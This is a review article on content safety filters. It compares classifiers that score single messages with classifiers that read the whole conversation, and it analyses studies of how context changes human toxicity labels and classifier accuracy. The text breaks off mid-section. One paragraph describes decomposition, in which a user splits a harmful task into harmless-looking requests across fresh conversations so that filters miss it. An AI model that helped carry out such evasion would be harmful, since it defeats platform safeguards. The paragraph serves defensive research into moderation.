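# Classifying single messages versus whole conversations in content safety filters

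## How a filter scores one message, and what it cannot see

A content safety filter is a program that sorts text into what may pass and what a platform should block, hide or send to a human reviewer. Newspapers and forums adopted these filters for their comment sections, and chatbot companies now place similar ones around their language models, the programs that write the replies. Many of the methods come from toxicity detectors, which researchers built to find abusive comments by scoring them one at a time. But people reply to each other, quote each other and joke, and the same words can be an insult in one thread and a film title in another. Researchers have therefore asked how much worse filters perform when they score messages singly, and what drawbacks come with giving them more of the conversation.

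The target message is the message the filter has to judge, and the parent message is the message the target directly replies to. Context is anything beyond the target message that bears on its label, such as earlier turns, quoted sources, the user's purpose, the deployment setting, or other conversations. A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. A single-message classifier receives only the target message, while a context-aware classifier also receives some of the context.

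### From text to score to decision

A toxicity detector gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be toxic. If a site sets its threshold at 0.8, the filter flags every comment that scores 0.8 or more. Whoever runs the site chooses the threshold and decides what happens to flagged comments.

The filter's score is based on human judgements. Raters read a large set of example comments and mark the toxic ones, and training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the raters' marks. The model therefore learns what people called toxic given what they were shown.

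A filter can wrongly flag a harmless message (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

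Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, 50 of them toxic, and its filter flags 60, of which 40 are toxic. The filter has made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Precision is 40/60, or 0.67; recall is 40/50, or 0.80; F1 is about 0.73. The false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the filter flags, is 20/950, or about 2%. Yet a third of the comments in the moderators' queue are harmless, because harmless comments are so much more common than toxic ones. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. It doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how the filter ranks the comments.

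### Perspective API

The best-documented detector of this kind is Perspective API, a service that other programs can call, launched in 2017 by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the model learned from hundreds of thousands of toxic and harmless comments labelled by human reviewers, and it scores a comment by its similarity to those that people had called toxic. A publisher could use the score to queue comments for moderators, warn a writer before posting, or let readers sort a thread. In Google's tutorial for programmers, *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting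 receives a low score and another sample comment receives 0.9.

Sources disagree about what a Perspective toxicity score of 0.9 means. According to ModsysML's *Google*, an integration guide that reprints notes on Perspective, three to ten raters tagged each training comment, the label was the share who called it toxic, and a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would call a comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that the score does not track severity, prevalence or agreement among raters, partly because Jigsaw normalised it against a collection that was half toxic and half not.

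Suppose a score of 0.9 is a true probability in a collection where half the comments are toxic, so the odds are nine to one. In a forum where one comment in fifty is toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before, the odds drop to 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. Researchers nonetheless picked thresholds such as 0.7 study by study, and often did not report them. A better threshold would not always have helped. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of political incivility never rose above 0.33 at any threshold, partly because incivility and toxicity are different things.

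The definition concerns a comment's effect on a discussion, but the raters who labelled the comments did not see the discussion. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, a paper with co-authors at Google and Jigsaw, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) state that people who had not read the parent message labelled Perspective's training comments. They say the same of Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments, where ten raters labelled each comment without seeing its parent. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, these comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites. They all appeared under articles, often as replies to other people.

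Perspective's request format had an optional context field, which could hold either an article and a parent comment or a list of messages. Google's *Class* reference for programmers describes the field's format but not any effect on the score. To include the parent message in the scoring, Xenos and colleagues joined its text to the target message and submitted the two as one comment. But Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. A long parent message placed first would therefore push the target message out of the scored text entirely.

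According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and is closing because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. They have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets for comparison in later work. Perspective's notion of toxicity will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

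### Why the single comment became the unit

Publishers urgently needed help with the volume of comments, which was reason enough to build a filter without context, even for people who thought context mattered. Google reported that when Perspective launched, a team at The New York Times was reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day by hand, and the paper allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Perspective was free, responded in about 100 milliseconds, took plain text without any preparation and returned one number, so it could work on any website, however its threads were structured. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, point out that the client's own software determined what text to send and what to do with the score. They add that detectors generally took individual messages, and that conversation-based systems were "still rare".

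Labels with context are also harder to get. Raters have to read more, which costs more, and it is difficult to check that they have read it. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) showed crowd-workers several preceding comments and found that the workers tended to ignore all of them. The researchers then cut the context down to the parent message and the title of the discussion. To make workers look at the parent, they also asked whether it was less toxic than the target, more toxic, or about the same.

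Most other researchers left out context because the available datasets didn't provide it in a usable form. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed ten public collections of toxic language. Annotators labeled messages without context in seven of them, and none of the ten included the text of both the target message and its parent with enough information to match them up. Anyone who wanted to train a classifier on replies together with their parent messages first needed a new dataset.

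The notes that ModsysML reprints also describe the restriction to individual comments as protecting users' privacy, since a model that receives only one comment cannot build up a picture of the person who wrote it.

### The limit on any single-message rule

Call the messages in a thread x₁, x₂ and so on, up to the target message xₜ. Let f be the scoring model and τ the threshold. A single-message classifier flags the target message when

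f(xₜ) ≥ τ

and a classifier that receives the whole thread flags it when

f(x₁, …, xₜ) ≥ τ.

A filter that receives only the target message gives it the same score in every thread, because the input is the same. If the message is harmful in one thread and harmless in another, the filter must get one of them wrong. A larger model or more training data will not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

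Xenos and colleagues give the example of "Keep the hell out", a reply to the message "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" A moderator who saw only the reply would probably call it toxic.

Suppose "Keep the hell out" appears 100 times on a site, and in 90 of them the sender is harmlessly talking about a film. A single-message filter gives all 100 copies the same score, so any threshold either flags them all, producing 90 false positives, or passes them all, producing 10 false negatives. The minimum is therefore 10 errors. Flagging copies at random does not reduce this, because a rule that flags each copy with probability q makes 90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q errors on average, which is smallest when q is zero. AUROC on these 100 messages is 0.5, with ties counted as half, however good the model is on other messages. An operator who thinks a missed threat is more than nine times as bad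 as a false alarm should flag all 100, even though this blocks the 90 harmless messages.

The same reasoning gives a floor for a whole site. For each distinct text x, the rule cannot avoid the smaller of two shares, the harmful copies or the harmless ones:

minimum error rate = Σₓ P(x) · min{P(harmful | x), P(harmless | x)}.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve with a given input. Adding input, such as the parent message, can lower this minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A particular classifier may still have a much higher error rate than the minimum if it makes poor use of the parent message.

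A single-message classifier can also do much worse than its floor without anyone noticing. If raters see "Keep the hell out" without the thread and all mark it toxic, a classifier trained on their labels will flag the phrase every time. It will be right every time on a test set labeled by the same raters, but wrong 90 times in 100 on the site. This kind of test can't detect those errors because it measures agreement with raters who, like the classifier, didn't see the thread.

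The limit also applies to longer messages, even though they hardly ever recur word for word, because repetition only makes the errors easy to count. A message written once could still have fitted into more than one thread, and the filter has to label it without knowing which thread it came from. Where the words alone settle the label, the error floor is zero, so the overall loss is slight if nearly all messages are like that. The argument proves that a limit exists, but its size has to be measured.

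### Four kinds of missing context

Earlier turns are the most familiar kind of missing context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of the comment "Great argument!", which reads as praise until one learns that the parent message called somebody "inherently stupid". Reading the thread makes this remark look worse, but it makes the one in the film example look more innocent.

Quoted material is also hard to judge from a single message, because a person who repeats an insult to report or condemn it uses the same words as the person who meant it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful messages) as hateful. The rest of the thread may not resolve this, because the quotation may come from a news article or document that nobody posted there.

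Whether a message is acceptable also depends on its purpose and setting, which the text alone may not show. In an example from Xenos and colleagues, an actor in a play about a murder may speak lines that would be illegal elsewhere, to an audience that has paid to hear them. Groups reclaim slurs that others use against them, and forums differ in how much swearing they tolerate. Scoring requests to Perspective can include a community identifier because, according to Google's *Class* entry for these requests, communities "may have different norms and rules". The entry describes the identifier as a step towards exploring models for particular communities.

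Finally, a label can depend on what the same person has written or asked in other conversations. This is a greater concern for a language model that answers questions than for a comment section, where acting on it may also seem intrusive. A user can divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition, and ask for each part in a fresh conversation. A filter that receives every turn of one conversation then lacks the context it needs, as a single-message classifier does. Two users can hold identical conversations, one out of curiosity and the other as one step of a harmful plan, and f(x₁, …, xₜ) has to give both the same score.

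## How preceding messages change human labels

To estimate how much a classifier misses by reading only single messages, researchers have people label the same message both alone and with the messages that came before it. People who see only the target message produce out-of-context labels, and people who also see some of the context produce in-context labels. In four experiments from 2020 to 2022, the share of labels that changed with context ranged from 5% to 38%. Their results also differed on whether context made messages look worse or better.

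### Random comments: about one label in twenty

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd-workers labelled each comment alone, and another also saw the parent message and the title of the discussion. No worker belonged to both groups, so none could remember the context when judging a comment alone. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers rounded their average vote to toxic or harmless.

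Labels differed for 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%). Nine comments (3.6%) were labeled toxic only when annotators saw the context and four (1.6%) only when they didn't, so the toxic share was 4.4% without context and 6.4% with it.

The 5% rate is large relative to the number of toxic comments. The workers without context called 11 comments toxic, and only seven of those were also toxic in context. A filter that reproduced the out-of-context labels would have caught seven of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, a recall of 0.44. It would also have flagged four comments that were not toxic in context, for a precision of 0.64.

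Some of the 13 changes may be due to chance. Suppose three in ten people would call a borderline comment toxic, with or without its parent message. Two panels of three would reach different verdicts on it 34% of the time. If 38 of the 250 comments were like this, about 13 labels would change even if context had no effect. A second panel without context would have shown how often this happens, but none of the four experiments reports one.

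The direction of the change is also uncertain in a sample this small. The researchers report a significant rise in toxicity, but if a changed label were equally likely to shift in either direction, at least nine of the 13 would shift towards toxic about 13% of the time. Their larger collection is better evidence. Workers labelled 10,000 comments alone and 10,000 others in context, and called 59 toxic in the first set (0.6%) and 151 in the second (1.5%). The two sets contained different comments, so individual label changes can't be counted, but a gap that wide between two random samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

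Xenos and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments. They kept the posts' existing out-of-context labels and had five new raters judge each post alongside its parent post. When they reduced each post's votes to toxic or harmless, 5.3% of the labels changed, almost exactly the Wikipedia rate.

### Measuring context sensitivity

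A yes-or-no label hides smaller shifts of opinion, so Xenos and colleagues also compared the votes themselves. For a post p, let s_oc(p) be the share of out-of-context raters who call it toxic, and s_ic(p) the share of in-context raters who do. Its context sensitivity is

δ(p) = s_oc(p) − s_ic(p).

A positive δ means that the post looks less toxic in context, and a negative δ that it looks more toxic.

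In one of their examples, a commenter tells somebody called Rex to find out some facts "before calling someone else ignorant". Without context, 80% of raters called this toxic. Among raters who could see the parent message, which ended "sorry for your ignorance", only 20% did, so δ = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For the reply "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", the share of raters who called it toxic rose from 36.6% without context to 80% with it, for a δ of about −0.43.

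Across the dataset, δ was zero for 66.1% of posts. The toxicity score was lower in context for 24.3% and higher for 9.6%.

These figures overstate how often context matters, because δ is noisy when few people vote. The paper reports ten out-of-context raters per post, but one of its examples has a score of 83.3%, which ten people cannot produce. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analysed the threads of Civil Comments and found that 66% of the comments had four raters, while some had many more. Scores from four votes are multiples of 0.25 and scores from five are multiples of 0.2. They can match only at 0 or 1, so δ can be zero only if both panels are unanimous. If every rater has a 10% chance of calling a post toxic, whether or not the parent is visible, all nine will call it harmless only 39% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, the post will seem sensitive to context when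 it isn't.

The yes-or-no labels have a similar problem. Yue and Vance called a comment toxic if at least half its raters did. By that rule, 7.2% of the replies in the Xenos dataset were toxic out of context and 1.2% in context. This net fall of 6.0 points exceeds the 5.3% of labels that Xenos and colleagues found to change at all, so the two teams must have used different thresholds. The "at least half" rule makes a fall more likely, because a panel of four needs only two toxic votes and a panel of five needs three. If each rater had the same 10% chance of calling the post toxic, a panel of four would label it toxic 5.2% of the time and a panel of five 0.9%, even though context had no effect.

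Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, also object that the two sets of labels came from different projects, run by different researchers on different crowdsourcing platforms, and very probably from different people. If the new raters were more tolerant, measured toxicity would have fallen even without the parent messages.

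### Swearing, lost tweets and thread length

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had the same pool of workers label tweets with and without the preceding messages. From a widely used collection of about 100,000 tweets, they kept the 8,018 for which at least one earlier message in the thread was still online. Three workers judged each tweet after reading the messages before it. About three months later, workers from the pool labeled the tweets alone. The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them alone and 800 (10%) when they saw them in context.

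Many of the changes involved swearing. In one example, a user announces with an obscenity that he is hanging up. The tweet follows a friend's joke about an imaginary phone call, full of the same obscenity, but read alone it looks like an angry end to a real call. Menini and colleagues checked every tweet against a list of profanities and measured how closely swearing matched the abusive label, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The coefficient was 0.77 for labels given to tweets alone and 0.39 for labels given in context.

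A small part of that drop is arithmetic, because phi cannot reach 1 when one of the two properties is much more common than the other. If 18% of the tweets contained profanity and 10% were abusive, phi could be at most about 0.7. The observed 0.39 is far below that, so the workers who read the thread did rely less on swear words.

In context, tweets with more messages before them were less likely to count as abusive. It is tempting to conclude that the more people read, the more they forgive, but the out-of-context labels follow the same pattern:

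| Earlier tweets available | Abusive, judged alone | Abusive, judged in context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 8.4 points |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 8.5 points |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 7.9 points |

People labeled tweets deep in a thread abusive less often even when they couldn't see the thread. Seeing it lowered the abusive share by about eight percentage points at every thread length. As a proportion of the tweets labeled abusive without context, the net reduction grew from 42% with one earlier tweet to 56% with six or more, but that last figure is based on only 165 tweets. A proper test of whether longer context has a larger effect would show people the same tweet with one earlier message and then with six, which Menini and colleagues didn't do.

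It is also unclear how much of a long thread the workers read, since crowd-workers in the Wikipedia study tended to skip long context. Menini and colleagues included a test item with a known answer among every five tweets, which catches careless labelling but may not reveal whether workers skipped the context.

Deleted tweets are a more serious weakness. By the time the researchers collected the threads in 2019, 55% of the non-abusive tweets in the original collection were still available but only about 38% of the abusive ones. Some users had probably deleted their own posts, and Twitter had suspended others. If the worst abuse was most likely to disappear, more of what was left would be friendly swearing, which annotators are less likely to label abusive when they see the context. The threads are also incomplete, so a message that would have made a reply look hostile may be missing, and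 the tweet shown just before the target isn't always the one it answers.

### A third label

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found the highest rate of change in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, where 38.3% of the labels changed when raters saw the parent message. They searched Reddit for comments containing any of 1,726 hate terms and paired each comment with its parent or a reply, which gave them 6,846 pairs. Two separate crowds labelled the target message in each pair as hate, neutral or counter-hate (the paper's label for counterspeech), and only one crowd saw the parent. Raters in that crowd had to wait a few seconds between the parent and the target, and again before they could answer, so that they would read both messages in order.

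The paper's table of changes is easy to misread, and its own prose describes it the wrong way round. Each row covers the messages with a given in-context label and shows how the other crowd had labelled them:

| In-context label | Hate when alone | Counter-hate when alone | Neutral when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

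According to the table's row labels, 34.2% of hateful comments and 55.1% of counter-hate comments looked neutral alone and became hate or counter-hate when raters saw the parent comment. The paper's text describes the opposite change, from hate or counter-hate to neutral, but its examples support the row labels. For instance, "A brick is more effective" was neutral by itself and hateful as a reply to somebody who wanted to hit a woman with a chair.

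With context, raters labelled 28% of the comments as hate, 23% as counter-hate and 49% as neutral. Weighting the rows by these shares gives an overall rate of change of about 38%, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives out-of-context totals of roughly 25% hate, 12% counter-hate and 63% neutral. So context raised the share of hate only a little, and mostly let raters recognise when a comment opposed hate.

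The measured rate of change partly reflects disagreement between raters here too. Yu and colleagues removed the least reliable raters one at a time to bring agreement up to a set standard, but 2,095 of the pairs, nearly a third, still did not meet it.

### The same trained people in both rounds

Ljubešić and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the differences between raters that affect the other studies. Ten master's students, who had each already labelled tens of thousands of comments, worked on 10,759 YouTube comments from 100 discussions of COVID-19 videos. In the first round they labelled entire threads and could see the video's title and description. Two weeks later they labelled the same comments in random order without context. Two students judged each comment in each round, and no student saw a comment twice.

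The students chose from four grades: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. The share of acceptable labels was 2.5 percentage points higher without context, a reliable but very small difference, with an effect size of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was most marked when one student called a comment violent and the other called it acceptable. The student with context chose violent in 62 of these pairs, and the student without context did so in only 23. For example, both students who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" alone called it acceptable, but the two who knew it was under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent.

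The students also agreed with each other more when they had context, by an average of 3.5 points on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement improved for eight of the ten students. Higher agreement doesn't prove that their labels were right, since people can share a mistake, but random noise would not have made in-context labels more consistent. The improvement was clearer for replies than for comments that started a thread.

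In the extreme cases the researchers examined, the subject of the video or the tone of the whole discussion usually decided the label, rather than the message just before the target. An experiment that shows raters only the parent message would miss these cases. Labelling a thread from top to bottom also lets people read long context with little extra work, and Ljubešić and colleagues say it costs about the same as labelling isolated comments.

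### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Messages | Selection | Labels that changed | Harmful share, alone and in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Random | 5.2% | 4.4%, 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Random | 5.3% | 7.2%, 1.2% (as counted by Yue and Vance) |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Surviving threads from an abuse dataset | At least 8.4% | 18%, 10% |
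| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit pairs | Search for hate words | 38.3% | About 25%, 28% |

The figure for tweets is a minimum because Menini and colleagues report totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

How often context changes a label depends heavily on which messages are sampled. Most random comments are bland, and a parent message won't make a remark about formatting insulting, for example. A search for hate words returns messages that are already borderline. Xenos and colleagues showed that selection matters even within a single site. They trained a model to predict δ, the gap between a post's scores with and without context, from the target message alone. They used it to choose 250 posts from the rest of Civil Comments, chose another 250 at random, and had new raters judge both sets in context. They called a post context-sensitive if the gap was larger than the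 sum of the two panels' standard errors. Of the posts chosen by the model, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones.

The rate depends just as much on how changes are counted. For random posts from this one site, it is 33.9% if any difference in score counts, 17.2% if the difference must exceed the standard errors, and 5.3% if the label must flip.

Having three labels instead of two also creates more ways to disagree. If Yu and colleagues had merged counter-hate and neutral into "not hate", switches between those two would not have counted, and the rate of change would have fallen from 38% to about 21%. That is still four times the rate for random comments. Selecting comments by searching for hate words probably explains much of the remaining difference. But Reddit also differs from Wikipedia and news sites, and no experiment has separated the two effects by using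 the same sampling and labels on several platforms.

Percentages can also look further apart than they are because they have different denominators. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, describe a dataset of Reddit threads in which trained annotators reported needing the context to judge a third of the abusive comments. In the version that Yue and Vance use, about 16% of the comments are abusive, so a third of these is roughly 5% of all comments. That 5% leaves out any comments that context showed to be harmless.

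### Why context sometimes raises toxicity and sometimes lowers it

Researchers describe the direction of these results inconsistently. Xenos and colleagues found that context made labels less toxic and call this "consistent" with the 2020 Wikipedia experiment, in which toxicity rose, although four people worked on both papers. Ljubešić and colleagues cite an earlier workshop paper on the same news comments, *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (2021), as evidence that context makes labels more toxic, but the figures in the longer paper show the opposite. Menini and colleagues, by contrast, note that their result is the opposite of the Wikipedia one.

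The mix of messages in each sample is part of the explanation. Context can remove a harmful label only from a message that looked harmful alone, and can add one only to a message that looked harmless. In the Wikipedia sample, context overturned four of the 11 toxic labels and only nine of the 239 harmless ones, but the toxic total still rose because there were so many more harmless labels to change. Among the tweets, 1,472 were labeled abusive without context, and context removed the label from at least 672 of them, or 46%. Chance exaggerates the gap between how often harmful and harmless labels change, because a rare verdict from a small panel often fails to repeat. If the panels were the same size and equally strict, chance alone would not push the total in either direction.

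What people use a platform for probably also matters. Friends swear at each other on Twitter, and the thread shows that they are friends. On a Wikipedia talk page, where editors argue over articles, the thread is more likely to reveal that a polite sentence is sarcastic. But differences in procedure could produce the same pattern. The Wikipedia workers who saw the parent message also had to compare its toxicity with that of the target, which may have made them more alert to insults. Much of the worst abuse was missing from the tweets, and the news comments had new raters. The YouTube experiment is the least susceptible to these problems, and it found a slight rise.

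Whether the parent message is toxic also affects the labels. Yue and Vance compared replies to toxic comments with replies to harmless ones in the news dataset. Out of context, raters were 2.48 times as likely to call a reply toxic if its parent was toxic, and in context this rose to 3.36 times. The in-context raters called fewer replies toxic overall, but those replies were more concentrated under toxic comments. Context alone may not explain the higher ratio, because the in-context labels were much rarer. Yue and Vance found that requiring more votes for a toxic label, which also makes toxic labels rarer, raises the ratio too.

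More recent work suggests that the direction also depends on whom a message is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write comments to go before and after each one, once as a harmful context and once as a harmless one. After the researchers removed poor-quality versions, 4,302 remained. Six people rated each item, three of them members of the group it was about. Where context changed the label, it tended to make statements about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, and statements about the other five groups harmless. The overall average hides these shifts, because 40% of items were toxic both with and without context. The results may not apply to real threads, because a model wrote the conversations and each one included a later comment that a filter would not have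 when the message arrived.

*ToxiREX* (2026) collected more detailed annotations of real Reddit comments. Annotators saw each comment in a reproduction of the site, stated its main toxic implication if they found one, and marked the words in the comment or its context that identified the subject. These marks can show whether the important words are in the target message or elsewhere in the thread, which comparing two labels cannot.

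## Whether classifiers improve when they can read the conversation

If people label a message differently after reading the thread, a classifier that receives the thread should match those labels better. A fair test trains two classifiers on the same labels from people who read the thread, gives the parent message to only one classifier, and scores both on new messages labeled the same way. Few published experiments meet all these conditions. Those that come closest found gains of a few points or none on ordinary comment threads. The gains are larger on replies that researchers collected because they are harmful only as answers to another message.

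### How to give a classifier the thread

The simplest method is to join the parent message and the target into one text. This works with any classifier, including ones that outsiders can't retrain, such as Perspective. But the classifier then can't distinguish the target from its parent, so a polite reply to an insult may score much the same as an insulting reply to a polite message.

Researchers who train their own classifiers usually mark where the earlier turns end and the last message begins. Most start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or its close relative RoBERTa. BERT was originally trained partly to predict whether one passage follows another, so it already accepts a pair of texts with a separator symbol between them. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) also added a marker to each word's vector (the list of numbers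 that represents the word) to show whether the word came from the earlier turns or the last message. Context raised F1 by 7.4 points with these markers and by 3.7 points without them. Some of that difference may be chance, since the two versions were 2.2 points apart even when neither received any context.

Another design uses one network for the parent and another for the target. Each network turns its text into a vector, and a final layer computes the score from both vectors. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) calls this late fusion, as opposed to the early fusion of joined texts. Late fusion keeps the target distinct, but the classifier can't compare a word in the target with a word in the parent, because the final layer receives only a vector for each text. It also takes more memory. Pavlopoulos and colleagues couldn't fit two copies of BERT on their graphics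 processor, so they used a smaller network, a BiLSTM, for the parent.

All of these methods treat the context as a single block of text, although real threads branch. Nouri and colleagues represented a Reddit thread as a graph, linking each comment to the one it answers and to the original post. BERT produces a vector for each comment, and a graph attention network then updates each vector with a mix of its neighbours' vectors, using learned weights. Each layer carries information one link further. To keep the graphs small, the researchers kept only the original post, its five top-voted replies, the top-voted reply to each of those, and the full chain of replies leading to the target comment. The median graph had nine comments.

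A general-purpose language model can take the thread as part of its prompt. Suvarna and colleagues gave such models separate labelled fields for the context, the statement and the reply, and asked whether the statement was harmful in its context. For Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, they had to join the three texts into one, so any comparison between the two kinds of system also compares two ways of supplying context.

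### No clear gain on random comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested several of these designs on 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of which were labelled by annotators who could see the context. They scored every classifier against these in-context labels. The BiLSTM and plain BERT models in the table were also trained on in-context labels, while the other two were trained on much larger collections labelled without context.

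| Classifier and method | AUROC, target only | AUROC, with parent |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, separate networks | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| BERT, with a BiLSTM for the parent | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| BERT, sentence pair | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| BERT trained on Civil Comments, joined text | 0.781 | 0.817 |
| Perspective, joined text | 0.793 | 0.819 |

No classifier did worse when given the parent message, but none improved by a statistically significant amount. When BERT was trained on out-of-context labels instead, it scored slightly lower with the parent message than without it.

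The experiment could easily have missed a real gain. Each round used 60% of the comments for training and 20% for the final test. Because toxic comments were rare, that left about 90 toxic examples for training and 30 for testing. The standard errors in the table range from 1.5 to 3.4 points, about as large as the differences between its columns.

### Why an average hides the benefit

Even a much larger test might show little, because most comments don't need context. Let s be the share of messages whose label depends on context. Let r be the share of those that a classifier gets right only when it has the context, and h the share of all other messages that it gets wrong only because of the extra text. The change in accuracy is

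gain = s·r − (1 − s)·h.

If 5% of messages depend on context and context fixes half of them, overall accuracy rises by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the extra text also causes errors on 1% of the other messages, the gain shrinks to about 1.6 points, and at 2.6% it disappears. Accuracy on the messages that depend on context still rises by 50 points in each case.

It therefore makes sense to evaluate classifiers on those messages separately, as Xenos and colleagues did with Perspective on their 10,000 news comments. They measured the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of raters who called the comment toxic after seeing its context. Adding the parent comment to Perspective's input made no visible difference across all the comments, and clearly reduced the error only among those with a context sensitivity |δ| of at least 0.2. With or without the parent, the error grew as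 |δ| increased, probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who never saw the thread.

This improvement doesn't prove that Perspective used the parent to interpret the reply. Most context-sensitive comments in this collection looked less toxic in context, so anything that lowered their scores would have reduced the error. Joining a harsh reply to a bland parent may lower the score simply because a smaller share of the text is harsh. Perspective's 501-character limit may also have contributed. Parents averaged 69 words and replies 57, or roughly 700 characters together, so if the limit already applied in 2021 and the parent came first, part of the reply often went unscored. Replacing the real parent with a random comment would show how much of the improvement came from such effects. Xenos and colleagues tried artificial parents, long and short, toxic and harmless, but report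 only that the error still rose with context sensitivity.

### Deciding when to fetch the thread

If only some messages need the thread, a filter could fetch it for those alone. Xenos and colleagues call the task of finding them context-sensitivity estimation. Their best model for predicting δ was a BERT regressor, which outputs a number rather than a category. Using only the target message, it ranked context-sensitive comments above the rest with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a linear model based on word frequencies. Adding the parent comment's text in a simple way did not help. The researchers suggest that a model can recognize from a reply such as "NO!!" alone that its meaning depends on something else.

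A predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 would save a lot of reading but miss many sensitive comments. Judging by the paper's chance-level baseline, about 13% of the comments were sensitive. If the scores for sensitive and other comments follow bell curves of equal width, fetching the thread for the top-scoring fifth of comments would find about 56% of the sensitive ones, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Human moderators could use the same score to decide when to open the parent message.

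The estimator may be worst at finding the replies that a filter most needs help with. The paper's formula counts a comment as sensitive in this test only if δ is positive, meaning that the comment looks more toxic alone than in context. High scores should therefore help a site avoid false alarms. A bland "I think so" that endorses a vicious remark has a negative δ, and little in its wording suggests a problem. The estimator did pick some comments of this kind among its 250 from the wider collection, including one that no rater called toxic alone and 60% called toxic in context.

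The researchers had the estimator score 20,000 unlabelled comments, added to its training set the 1,000 it rated most sensitive, along with its own scores, and trained it again. Its error fell over several rounds, though the gains shrank after the fourth.

### Small gains even where context often matters

Context changed 38% of the human labels on the Reddit comments of Yu and colleagues, so averaging can't explain the modest results there. The researchers trained RoBERTa on labels assigned in context, once with the target comment alone and once with the parent and target together, which makes the comparison a fair test. Weighted F1, which averages the scores for hate, counter-hate and neutral by how common each label is, rose from 0.58 to 0.61. Counter-hate gained most, from 0.38 to 0.44.

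Extra training helped both versions. The researchers added comments on which raters had agreed less, and first trained the model to recognise whether a reply agrees with or attacks its parent. This raised the version without context from 0.58 to 0.61 and the version with context from 0.61 to 0.64, their best result. Context therefore added 0.03 with or without the extra training. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their strongest result is the rise from 0.58 to 0.64, which combines the effects of context and extra training. They did not mark the rise from 0.58 to 0.61 with context alone as significant. The test set had only about 710 comments, so a three-point gain in accuracy is about 20 comments.

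A classifier that reads only the target message does better than one might expect because it learned from labels assigned in context. It can learn what a given wording usually means, even though it can't tell which meaning applies in a particular case. The context-aware version also made poor use of the parent message. Among the errors that the parent helped correct, 48% were cases where the target lacked information and 27% involved negation. But negation and rhetorical questions still accounted for more than half of the 200 remaining errors that the researchers examined from the best model.

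### A harder task is not evidence against context

Adding context seems to have made classification much worse in Menini and colleagues' study. Their BERT classifier had an F1 of 0.893 on single tweets and 0.766 when it also received the preceding tweet. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) and Nouri and colleagues both cite this work as evidence that context can fail to help or even hurt.

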